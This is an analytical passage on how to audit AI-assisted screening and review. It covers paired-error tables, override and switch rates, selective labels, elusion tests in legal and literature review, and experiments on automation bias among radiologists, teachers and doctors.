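Measuring independence directly requires knowing the right answers and recording which ones the reviewer and the model each got wrong. Amoei and colleagues propose an audit in which clinicians write down their diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's answer. A fixed version of the model then works from the same information, without seeing the clinician's answer, and the auditors score both against a standard they chose beforehand. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

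Every case then falls into one of four cells: both right, only the model wrong, only the person wrong, or both wrong. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, published counts that can fill such a table. In their experiment, 22 endoscopists assessed videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, with and without an AI system. Sorting their 1,034 decisions by the endoscopist's answer without AI gives:

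| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist right without AI | 640 | 70 |
| Endoscopist wrong without AI | 240 | 84 |

The endoscopists were wrong in 31% of all decisions and the AI in 15%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 48 decisions, but both were wrong in 84. The correlation between their errors, the r in the earlier formula for shared misses, is about 0.21. The endoscopists were wrong in 27% of the cases the AI got right and in 55% of the cases it got wrong.

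The same calculation works for any two reviewers if someone has planted errors for them to find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this with scientific papers and automated reviewers. If one system detects 80% of the errors and another detects 91%, they will agree on about 75% of the errors even if their detections are unrelated, so raw overlap is a poor measure of independence. After correcting for this chance agreement, the correlations between reviewers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. The reviewers agreed more about which papers were difficult than about which errors to flag.

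If the employer built its table only from the 300 wrong exclusions, the table would have no "AI right" column. It could show how many of the filter's mistakes a person catches, but not whether people find those applications harder to judge than others. To measure that, the employer also needs suitable applicants whom the filter passed.

### Switches and overrides

The paired table describes what people know before they see the model's answer. Switches and overrides measure what they do afterwards. A switch is a change from the person's own first answer, and an override is a decision against the model's answer. Counting overrides requires only the person's final decision, but counting switches also requires their first answer.

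*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a broader switching rate, the share of all decisions that AI assistance changes, and treats it as a measure of behaviour rather than quality. By that broader measure the endoscopists switched in 122 of 1,034 decisions, or 12%. Whether that was good depends on who was right:

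| Before seeing the AI's answer | Decisions | Changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, endoscopist wrong | 240 | 86 became right (36%) |
| AI wrong, endoscopist right | 70 | 20 became wrong (29%) |
| Both right | 640 | 11 became wrong (2%) |
| Both wrong | 84 | 5 became right (6%) |

The top two rows correspond to two measures in *Knowing About Knowing*. Relative AI reliance is the share of the endoscopists' errors that they corrected when the AI was right, here 0.36. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct answers they kept when the AI was wrong, here 50 out of 70, or 0.71. The bottom two rows show that people sometimes change their minds on a second viewing for reasons other than following the AI.

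The percentage depends heavily on the denominator. Those 20 cases in which a wrong AI answer replaced a correct human one are 2% of all decisions, 16% of all switches and 29% of the cases in which the human was initially right and the AI was wrong. Roser and colleagues seem to have confused two denominators in their abstract. They report that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but their counts give 31 out of 710, or 4%. The 9% is the share of switches that went from right to wrong when the AI was right.

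Studies that collect only a final answer can't make these distinctions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers often count any wrong answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. By that method, the endoscopists over-relied in 99 of the 154 cases where the AI was wrong (64%), but in 79 of those 99 they had made the same mistake without AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that researchers can't infer anything about reliance when the first answer already matches the advice, as it did in 70% of the endoscopists' decisions.

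Overrides should also be split by whether the AI was right. The endoscopists' final answer went against the AI in 220 decisions, an override rate of 21%. Only 55 of those overrides were correct, and the other 165 replaced a correct AI answer with a wrong one. The endoscopists were right 69% of the time without AI and 74% with it, and they would have been right 85% of the time if they had always accepted its answer. These percentages would differ in a clinic, because the videos were selected and more than half showed cancer or precancerous changes. Public services that log override rates rarely have the correct answers available, so it is hard to say whether a high or a low rate is better.

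When it is impractical to ask reviewers for a judgment before they see the model's output, a control group can partly replace that first judgment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people with and without AI assistance on 122 questions about which the model was unsure. One type of assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On the questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. Such a comparison can show the average effect of the assistance, but not which people changed their answers.

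A study also has to specify what the reviewer sees. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays generally became less accurate when they saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. They improved again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence. A study that recorded only the first and last answers would have missed the drop in accuracy between them.

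### How many cases an audit needs

Shared errors are rare when both parties are fairly accurate, so the paired-error audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could refuse a model if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as would be expected under independence. In their hypothetical hospital, about 7 shared errors would be expected in 1,000 cases, so the limit is between 8 and 9. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval is below the limit, which in a 1,000-case audit means no more than two shared errors.

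Even a pair whose errors are independent would pass that test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. Most of the failures at 1,000 cases would be inconclusive, meaning that the interval spans the limit. For inconclusive results, Amoei and colleagues recommend that the hospital either judge more cases or restrict where it uses the model. If the hospital loosened the limit to twice the predicted number of shared errors, an independent pair would still pass only about 40% of 1,000-case audits.

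Asking more people about the same cases does not solve this. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran bug-finding software three times on each of eight pieces of code. Treating the 24 results as independent made one version look significantly better than another (p = 0.017). Treating each piece of code as one unit raised the p-value to 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Roser and colleagues' 1,034 decisions likewise come from only 22 people and at most 96 videos, so the correlation of 0.21 is less certain than the number of decisions suggests.

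One audit is not enough. A new version of a model can be more accurate on average but less useful alongside clinicians, if its remaining errors are ones that clinicians also make. Clinicians may also defer to the model more as they get used to it. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to recalculate the paired counts on samples from everyday practice and to repeat the full audit after any significant update. They acknowledge that this will be hardest where suppliers update their models often, and a hospital that had just finished judging 20,000 cases might have to start again.

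## Auditing the items the model rejected

The invented employer knows that 300 of its 6,000 rejected applicants should have gone forward. A real employer would have to estimate that number, and it can't do so from the applications that the filter passed.

Suppose managers assess all 4,000 applicants the model passed and find 1,200 suitable people. Precision is then 30%. If nobody reads the other 6,000 applications, anywhere from none to all of those applicants could be suitable, so recall could be anywhere between 17% and 100%. Assessing the passed applicants more carefully doesn't narrow that range. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no procedure relying only on judgments of passed items can put a useful limit on what a filter missed.

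### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of gap in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail decisions as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases him. The released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a model that predicts well for them may predict badly for those the judge jails. Medical researchers have a similar problem, called verification bias, when they estimate a test's accuracy only from patients whose doctors then ordered a definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias back to a 1983 paper.

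One common correction gives extra weight to passed people who resemble the rejected ones. This requires every kind of person to have some chance of passing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely a reasonable assumption, since people whom experts can very easily screen out never appear in the data. A filter with a fixed cut-off breaks the requirement completely, because nobody below the cut-off can pass. When the decision-maker saw something that the data lack, such as how a defendant behaved in court, the method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible answers. An employer can avoid this gap in the data by saving everything its filter used.

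Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges are stricter than others. They started with the defendants a lenient judge had released, had the model choose more of them to detain until it was as strict as a stricter judge, and compared how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of those the stricter judge released did. An employer with one filter and one cut-off has no equivalent of the lenient judge, but it could create something similar with an audit that assesses a random sample of the rejected applications.

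### Agreement, acceptance, overlap and audit

An employer might hope to avoid that expense by using information it already has. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) work out how much each kind of information could reveal even with unlimited data. In their example, three AI reviewers screen 1,000 papers submitted to a hypothetical venue. Human experts read only the 200 papers that at least one AI reviewer nominated, and accept 120 of them. The venue wants to know how many of the other 800 the experts would have accepted.

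Agreement between the AI reviewers doesn't answer this, because they may share the same errors. Unless the venue can assume that the reviewers err independently, it can't tell from the nominations alone whether the experts would accept all 200 papers or none.

Based on the experts' acceptances, precision is 60% and recall is between 13% and 100%. Recall would be 13% (120 out of 920) if all 800 unread papers were acceptable, and 100% if none were.

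Overlap between the AI reviewers' nominations can lower the upper limit on recall. Of the 120 accepted papers, each reviewer alone nominated 30, each pair shared 6 that the third did not nominate, and all three nominated the remaining 12. Among the papers the third reviewer did not nominate, the first found 30 that the second missed, the second found 30 that the first missed, and both found 6. If their finds were independent, all three reviewers would have missed 30 × 30 / 6, or 150, acceptable papers. This is another form of the capture–recapture calculation. Shared blind spots make the reviewers' nominations positively dependent, which again makes the estimate too low, so 150 is a minimum as long as one reviewer's nomination of an acceptable paper doesn't make the other's less likely. Recall is then at most 120 out of 270, which narrows the range to 13–44%.

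The floor stays at 13% because papers that none of the three can recognise don't affect the overlap. The assumption can also fail if AI reviewers specialise in different subjects. They would overlap very little even if they missed almost nothing, and the formula would then greatly overestimate the number of missed papers.

Only an audit avoids assumptions about the AI reviewers. If experts read 192 randomly chosen papers from the 800 rejected papers, the venue can estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, or 5% of the whole collection, with 95% confidence, however many AI reviewers it uses. The uncertainty in recall is larger. For example, if the experts accepted 36 of the 192, the estimate would be 150 missed papers, give or take 50, and recall would be between 38% and 55%.

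Chang and Zhang also compare the audit with adding a fourth AI reviewer, for a venue that has capacity for 200 more expert reviews. The three existing reviewers have 90 unique finds in total, an average of 30 each. A fourth of the same kind should add at most 30 acceptable papers on average, because its unique finds must have been missed by three other reviewers rather than two. The audit should find at least 36 if the reviewers are positively dependent, and it also gives an estimate for the papers it leaves unread. But the audit uses nearly all 200 expert reviews, while adding a fourth reviewer would require experts to read only its new nominations, which could be far fewer.

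### The elusion test

Lawyers call this kind of audit an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search an enormous collection for relevant documents, and software helps decide which ones people read. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. The test estimates that share by having someone read a random sample of the unreviewed documents.

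The employer's true elusion is 300 out of 6,000, or 5%. A random sample of 300 rejected applications would contain about 15 wrong exclusions. If the auditors recognised exactly those 15, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 170 to 490 wrong exclusions in the whole pile, corresponding to recall between 71% and 88%. This range is still wide, but much narrower than 17% to 100%.

Elusion can be low even when recall is poor if relevant items are rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a collection in which 1% of items are relevant and an audit shows that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of the total. The filter could still have missed half of the relevant items.

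A sample with no errors in it is easy to over-interpret. If a share p of the pile is wrong, the chance that n random items are all correct is:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of the rejected items were rejected wrongly, the probability that a random sample of n contains no errors is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest error rate consistent with an error-free sample at 95% confidence. If an employer reads a random 300 of 6,000 rejected applications and finds no errors, the error rate could still be 1%, or about 60 people.

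Lowering that number requires much more reading. To rule out 10 or more wrong exclusions, the employer would have to read about 1,550 rejected applications and find no errors. To rule out even one, it would have to read 5,700. A cleverer audit design can't avoid most of this reading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of rejected items an audit must read grows in proportion to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses to be ruled out, even if the auditors use what they have already read to choose each item and also read everything the filter passed.

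According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, which led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" among legal reviewers. But recall can remain very uncertain even when elusion is estimated this precisely, and *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately samples can estimate recall. Suppose a review finds 1,000 relevant documents and discards a million, and a sample of 2,399 discarded documents contains nothing relevant. The discard pile could still contain about 1,250 relevant documents, so recall could be as low as 44%.

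### Random, targeted and planted samples

Auditors can check a random sample of the rejected items to estimate how many errors the full set contains. They can also look where they expect errors, or check what happened to items whose right answer they already know. These methods are useful for different purposes, and one recent literature review used all three.

*Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries* (Lee and Song, 2026) reviews how surgeons decide whether to operate on a common type of pelvic fracture. Song was the only human screener at first. GPT-5.6 Sol read the titles of 420 records and proposed excluding 304. Song reviewed an AI-assisted audit of these exclusions instead of checking each one. The audit confirmed that the model had kept every paper on a list of known important ones, and it found no mistakes in 27 excluded titles that mentioned both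 lateral compression and either treatment or instability. The model then read the abstracts of the remaining 116 records and proposed excluding 77. Song reviewed and confirmed all 77 exclusions.

During peer review, Lee screened a random sample of 30 excluded records without seeing the earlier decisions. He agreed with all 20 exclusions made on titles, but would have kept 2 of the 10 made on abstracts, and both papers were eligible. Song then rescreened the other 75 abstracts without seeing the model's proposals or his own earlier decisions, and found four more eligible papers. At least six of the 77 confirmed exclusions were wrong, and the review grew from 31 papers to 37.

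Song overrode none of the model's proposals on his first pass, which could easily have been taken as evidence that the model was accurate. He found four of the errors once the proposals were hidden. Seeing the model's answers may have anchored him the first time, but the comparison can't isolate that effect, because by the second pass he had spent much longer with the literature and knew that Lee had found two mistakes.

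The earlier checks could not have found these six errors because both covered decisions made on titles, and the errors came later. Even at the title stage, the list of known papers could only test whether the model kept papers the team already had in mind, and the 27 targeted titles could only reveal errors that fitted a particular suspicion. Targeting takes little work and finds errors when the suspicion is right, but the employer couldn't use the error rate among near-misses to estimate the rate for all 6,000. Lee and Song also followed up references and citations and repeated their database searches, and found 297 new records but no eligible papers. These searches could not have exposed the six either, because the team skipped any record it had already screened.

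The random sample was small, so it was more useful for detecting a problem than for measuring it. Two errors out of 10 would suggest about 15 among the 77, more than twice as many as Song and Lee eventually found. Finding no errors in 20 titles would still be compatible with about 40 errors among the 297 that remained excluded. The true number is probably much lower, since many titles are obviously irrelevant, but Song and Lee acknowledge that they may have missed papers at that stage.

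Lee's sample of 35 also included five records that had gone forward to full reading, so that he couldn't tell how many were exclusions. Planted records like these test how well the auditor recognises eligible papers. Lee kept all five, which is encouraging, but someone who recognises only 55% of eligible papers would still do the same 5% of the time.

The auditor's own errors affect the estimate. The employer's blind reviewers miss 20% of suitable people and wrongly put back 5% of unsuitable people. Given 300 rejected applications, a reviewer would flag about 26, including 12 wrong exclusions and 14 false alarms. Someone has to assess the flagged people more thoroughly, as Song did by reading the full papers. Otherwise the employer would count the false alarms too and estimate 525 wrong exclusions.

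Hiding the model's label prevents a larger error. If the auditor saw the word "reject" on each application and deferred to it half the time, she would recover only 6 of the 15 wrong exclusions, and the estimate for the pile would fall from 300 to 120. If she found no wrong exclusions in a sample of 300, the pile could still contain up to about 150 of them, instead of 60. Hiding the label is not enough if she knows that the whole sample comes from the reject pile, so the sample should also include some applications the model passed.

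### Stopping rules and guidance

Literature-screening tools often rank the records and leave the team to decide when to stop reading. In *Individual versus group-based interventions*, the reviewers stopped after reading 51% of the 6,217 records in the tool. They noted that the tool's developers recommend reading only 5–35%, and that general advice is to read at least 20%. The methods section describes no check of the 3,065 records that the tool excluded. The tool may well have been right about nearly all of them, but the reviewers could not tell from the share they had read how many eligible papers were in the rest. If they had checked a random sample of 300 excluded records and found no eligible papers, that would have suggested the tool had missed at most about 30, compared with the 71 studies the review included.

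Lewis and colleagues distinguish heuristic stopping rules, which rely on patterns from earlier reviews, from certification rules, which use a random sample to give a statistical guarantee. One heuristic stops the review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant document found. The 2,399 comes from a sampling formula, although the rule takes no sample. The choice of rule can matter a great deal in law, where courts have sanctioned parties for missing their stated targets.

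Even a stopping rule based on a random sample can be biased if the team keeps checking whether it has reached its target. A common method is to identify a random set of relevant documents in advance and stop as soon as the review has found the target share of them. Lewis and colleagues show that this stops too early on average, because the estimate sometimes reaches the target by luck. In their simplest example, with a target of 50% and a set of ten, average recall is about 45%. Waiting for one more document from the set often corrects the average, and a stricter version of the rule guarantees the target with a chosen level of confidence.

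Elusion tests have the same weakness. A sample of 300 from a pile with 58 wrong exclusions has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. An employer that kept drawing new samples would have a 40% chance of getting such a sample within ten tries. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the team to fix both the filter and the audit rule before looking at any audit results.

The main guidance for evidence reviews is much less specific. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 position statement from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, and three similar organisations. The four organisations hold reviewers responsible for their decision to use AI, and ask for human supervision and public information on how each tool works and how well it has performed. Cochrane also endorses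 the RAISE initiative's recommendations, which include continuous monitoring and validation of the tool's output. As Wang-Silvanto and colleagues summarise it, none of this guidance sets a minimum recall, an audit sample size or a rule for when to stop, and they write that formal guidelines for validating AI tools are lacking.

Their own study, funded by the drug company Astellas, used a more cautious design. A person and a machine-learning tool each screened 1,307 abstracts, and the team compared the results with a finished review that had used no AI. The tool's recall was between 82% and 87% at successive checkpoints, above the team's target of 70%. A tool could meet that target while excluding three in every ten relevant papers. That may be tolerable when a person also reads every abstract, but it would be hard to defend for records that no person reads.

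## Experiments that give reviewers a wrong model answer

Song's second pass through the pelvic-fracture abstracts could not isolate the effect of seeing the model's proposals, but experiments can get closer. Researchers take items with known answers, show reviewers a model's answers, some of which are wrong, and compare the reviewers' accuracy on the items with wrong answers with the accuracy of unaided review.

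The earlier arithmetic used a guess that reviewers defer to a wrong label half the time (a = 0.5). Comparing people who saw the wrong answer with an unaided group can replace that guess with an estimate. The unaided group shows how many of the errors people catch alone, and we can estimate a from how many fewer the other group catches. Many experiments have no unaided group, which makes their results easy to misread.

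### Wrong answers on medical scans

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. What looked like an AI system suggested a category each time, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

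| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The gaps of 37 to 60 points overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of right ones. Nobody read the mammograms unaided, so the two effects can't be separated. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and right suggestions raised it by about 30.

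In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had flagged something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the marks and 23% with them. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the drop for moderately experienced readers is four readings.

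A filter's wrong exclusion is more like a cancer that the software leaves unmarked than a false alarm, which at least draws the reviewer's attention to something. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms, then read the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool's errors were its own, but the researchers had picked the cases so that it missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers found to between five and six.

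If deference explains the whole fall, a is about 0.45, close to the value assumed in the employer example. Two such readers whose misses were otherwise unrelated would both miss 37% of these cancers, more than the 29% that one reader missed when working without the AI.

Deference may not explain the whole fall in sensitivity. On scans the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly did not call back, unexpectedly rose from 21% to 39%. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious unaided. Only two did when the image carried three AI marks. Those marks had suspicion scores between 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. But the AI round always came second, and readers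 who had simply become less inclined to call women back would also have shown lower sensitivity and higher specificity. Reversing the order for half the readers would have helped to separate these explanations.

The eye-tracking data weakly support the deference explanation. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 gaze fixations per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib attributing the undetected lesions to reduced search effort. But the difference is about one fixation over a 30-second reading, which seems a small change to explain the loss of four or five cancers out of 14.

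### When the wrong answer comes from a colleague

People also anchor on each other's opinions, so an experiment with only an AI condition can't show whether the effect is specific to AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI grader. A checklist stated which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade. It was 8 in one version, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 in the other, which made it too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

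In the harsh version, teachers' final grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade when they thought a colleague had marked the work, and 1.59 when they thought an AI had. After controlling for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague average. In the lenient version, the averages were 1.93 and 1.81 respectively, and chance could explain the difference. Teachers therefore deferred more to the AI only when the error hurt the pupil, and an unduly harsh grade that a teacher lets stand corresponds to a wrong exclusion.

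The wrong grade itself may have mattered more than its label. Teachers left nearly half of the three-point error in place even when the grade was labelled as a colleague's. Under either label, they left more of the lenient error in place. However, no group graded the exercise without seeing a grade, so some of the remaining error might reflect teachers who would have departed from the checklist anyway.

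Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers seeing the strict AI as competent, but their evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for their main result. They asked teachers about the grader's competence only after the teachers had decided on a grade, and teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions. The effect looked largest among teachers who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap with those for their comparison groups.

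*Putting a Human in the Loop*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, describes an earlier experiment that also matched human and machine advice. In it, 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, predicted other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could get an estimate from a person or from a statistical model, and the researchers had selected human estimates almost identical to the model's. When students could not change the estimate they received, 66% chose the model. Letting them adjust it raised that figure by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions.

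The students' adjustments reduced accuracy on average, and the students adjusted the model's estimates less often than the human ones. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, whether the estimates came from the model or a person. A useful human check would correct large errors more often. But the students had little information beyond the profile, and perhaps no way to recognise a bad estimate. A reviewer with a full job application is in a better position to spot one.

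### Training, pay and attitudes

Teaching reviewers how AI fails is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors who had already had such training, in a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. In the trial, which ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

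The doctors with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 84.9% and 90.5% for the others. Statistical adjustment widened these differences to 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. Only half of each doctor's cases in the first group had flawed recommendations, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large, at 28 and 37 points. Some doctors may never have seen the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

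These figures measure the harm from getting wrong advice instead of right advice. The trial had no unaided group, so it can't show how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. It does show that wrong advice still did a great deal of harm after 20 hours of training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) examined what else might reduce that harm.

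Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no meaningful difference to accuracy in a much larger experiment. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four were wrong. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, which casts some doubt on the idea that reviewers trust a system because its first answers were good.

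The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of errors with garbled digits, about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those they could spot only by applying a rule from the instructions. Overall, they judged 66% to 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with the 57% a worker would have scored by rejecting all seven without looking.

Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and they were no less accurate overall. An organisation that asks reviewers to justify every override, but lets them accept with a click, similarly makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

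Beck and colleagues also had survey answers about attitudes to AI that 1,230 of the workers had given a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate than enthusiasts, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. This finding is of limited use for choosing reviewers, because more than half the suggestions were wrong, which gave an advantage to anyone inclined to reject them. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, and might have been the less accurate group if only one in twenty suggestions had been wrong.

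### Harm on model errors and the net effect

The same problem affects any overall accuracy figure from these experiments. Suppose that seeing a right answer raises a reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 90%, and seeing a wrong one lowers it from 70% to 40%. Over 1,000 cases, the result depends on how often the model is wrong:

| Model wrong in | Reviewer right alone | Reviewer right with the model | Net effect |
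|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of cases | 795 | 875 | +80 |
| 25% of cases | 775 | 775 | 0 |
| 50% of cases | 750 | 650 | −100 |

The reviewer behaves identically in every row, losing 30 points on the cases that the model gets wrong. In an experiment, the researchers choose the row by setting how often the displayed answer is wrong. The displayed answers were wrong for 30% of the 40 later mammograms in the Dratsch experiment, 47% of those that Taib and colleagues used, and 57% of the scored figures in *Bias in the Loop*. Researchers need many errors to measure the harm each one does, but an employer can't infer a tool's net effect from an experiment in which the tool was wrong ten times as often as it is in use.

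In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) measured both effects using errors that an AI assistant really made. American courts can rule by default against people who don't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, but court staff should first check that the creditor's paperwork meets the legal requirements. The researchers had 66 law students each check 12 real files from Los Angeles against seven requirements. Some of the students, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that judged whether each requirement was met and quoted the passages it relied on.

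Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for students without it, and took 26% less time. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, slightly less often than the students who used it, although that difference could be chance. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes. They accepted some that unassisted students had avoided on the same files, but the assistant's correct recommendations prevented more mistakes than its wrong ones caused.

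The gain did less to help reviewers catch defective paperwork, which is the main purpose of the review. Only 89 of the 1,428 judgments that each group made involved an unmet requirement. Unassisted students caught 67 of these defects and assisted students caught 75. The assisted group made about 76 fewer errors overall, so nearly nine-tenths of its advantage came from rejecting paperwork that was in order less often. Six of the eight extra catches concerned the requirement that the creditor not ask for more than was requested in the original complaint. On another requirement, proof of who now owned the debt, each group missed three of the six defects.

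Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people can correct a model while benefiting from it. The unassisted students probably did better than ordinary court staff would have, because the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys spend about four. Worledge and colleagues found serious defects in six of 92 randomly sampled requests for default judgment, and the court had rejected none of the 92.

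The quotations may have helped, since checking a quoted passage is quicker than searching 55 pages for it. Citations can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. In the earlier formula, *a* was 0.08 without a supporting citation and 0.65 with one. The doctors judged whether a source supported the advice, so some may have called a source supportive because the advice had already persuaded them. For comparison, the endoscopists in the Barrett's oesophagus study gave up 29% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

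Harm was even rarer in a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings in which pathologists saw the model's prediction, which was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). Pathologists' accuracy improved more often than it fell. It fell in 32 readings, and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

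Other mammography studies also found benefits. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read screening mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI while an eye tracker followed their gaze. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the AI made them better at separating cancers from normal scans, as measured across all possible cut-offs, while sensitivity and specificity stayed about the same. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* mentions a study published a week after the one by Taib and colleagues, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. These results could hold even if radiologists using AI do much worse on the cancers it misses, as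 long as it misses few.

The net effect over all patients is probably the right measure for a hospital choosing whether to buy a tool, but it is a poor one for the invented employer's 6,000 rejected applications. The blind reviewer recovers 240 of the 300 wrong exclusions and correctly upholds 5,415 of the other 5,700 rejections, so she is right 94.25% of the time. A reviewer who approves every rejection without reading it recovers none of the 300 but is right 95% of the time.

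### From the laboratory to everyday work

Everyday reviewers might defer more or less than the people in these experiments. Taib and colleagues used 14 cancers that the AI had missed and only six normal scans that it had correctly passed, so its negative result was wrong 14 times out of 20. In ordinary screening, few women have cancer, so a negative result is nearly always right. A radiologist who learns this over months has more reason to relax than the ten readers in the study, who had little experience of using AI. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that people used to a reliable system might overlook a decline in its performance after a software update.

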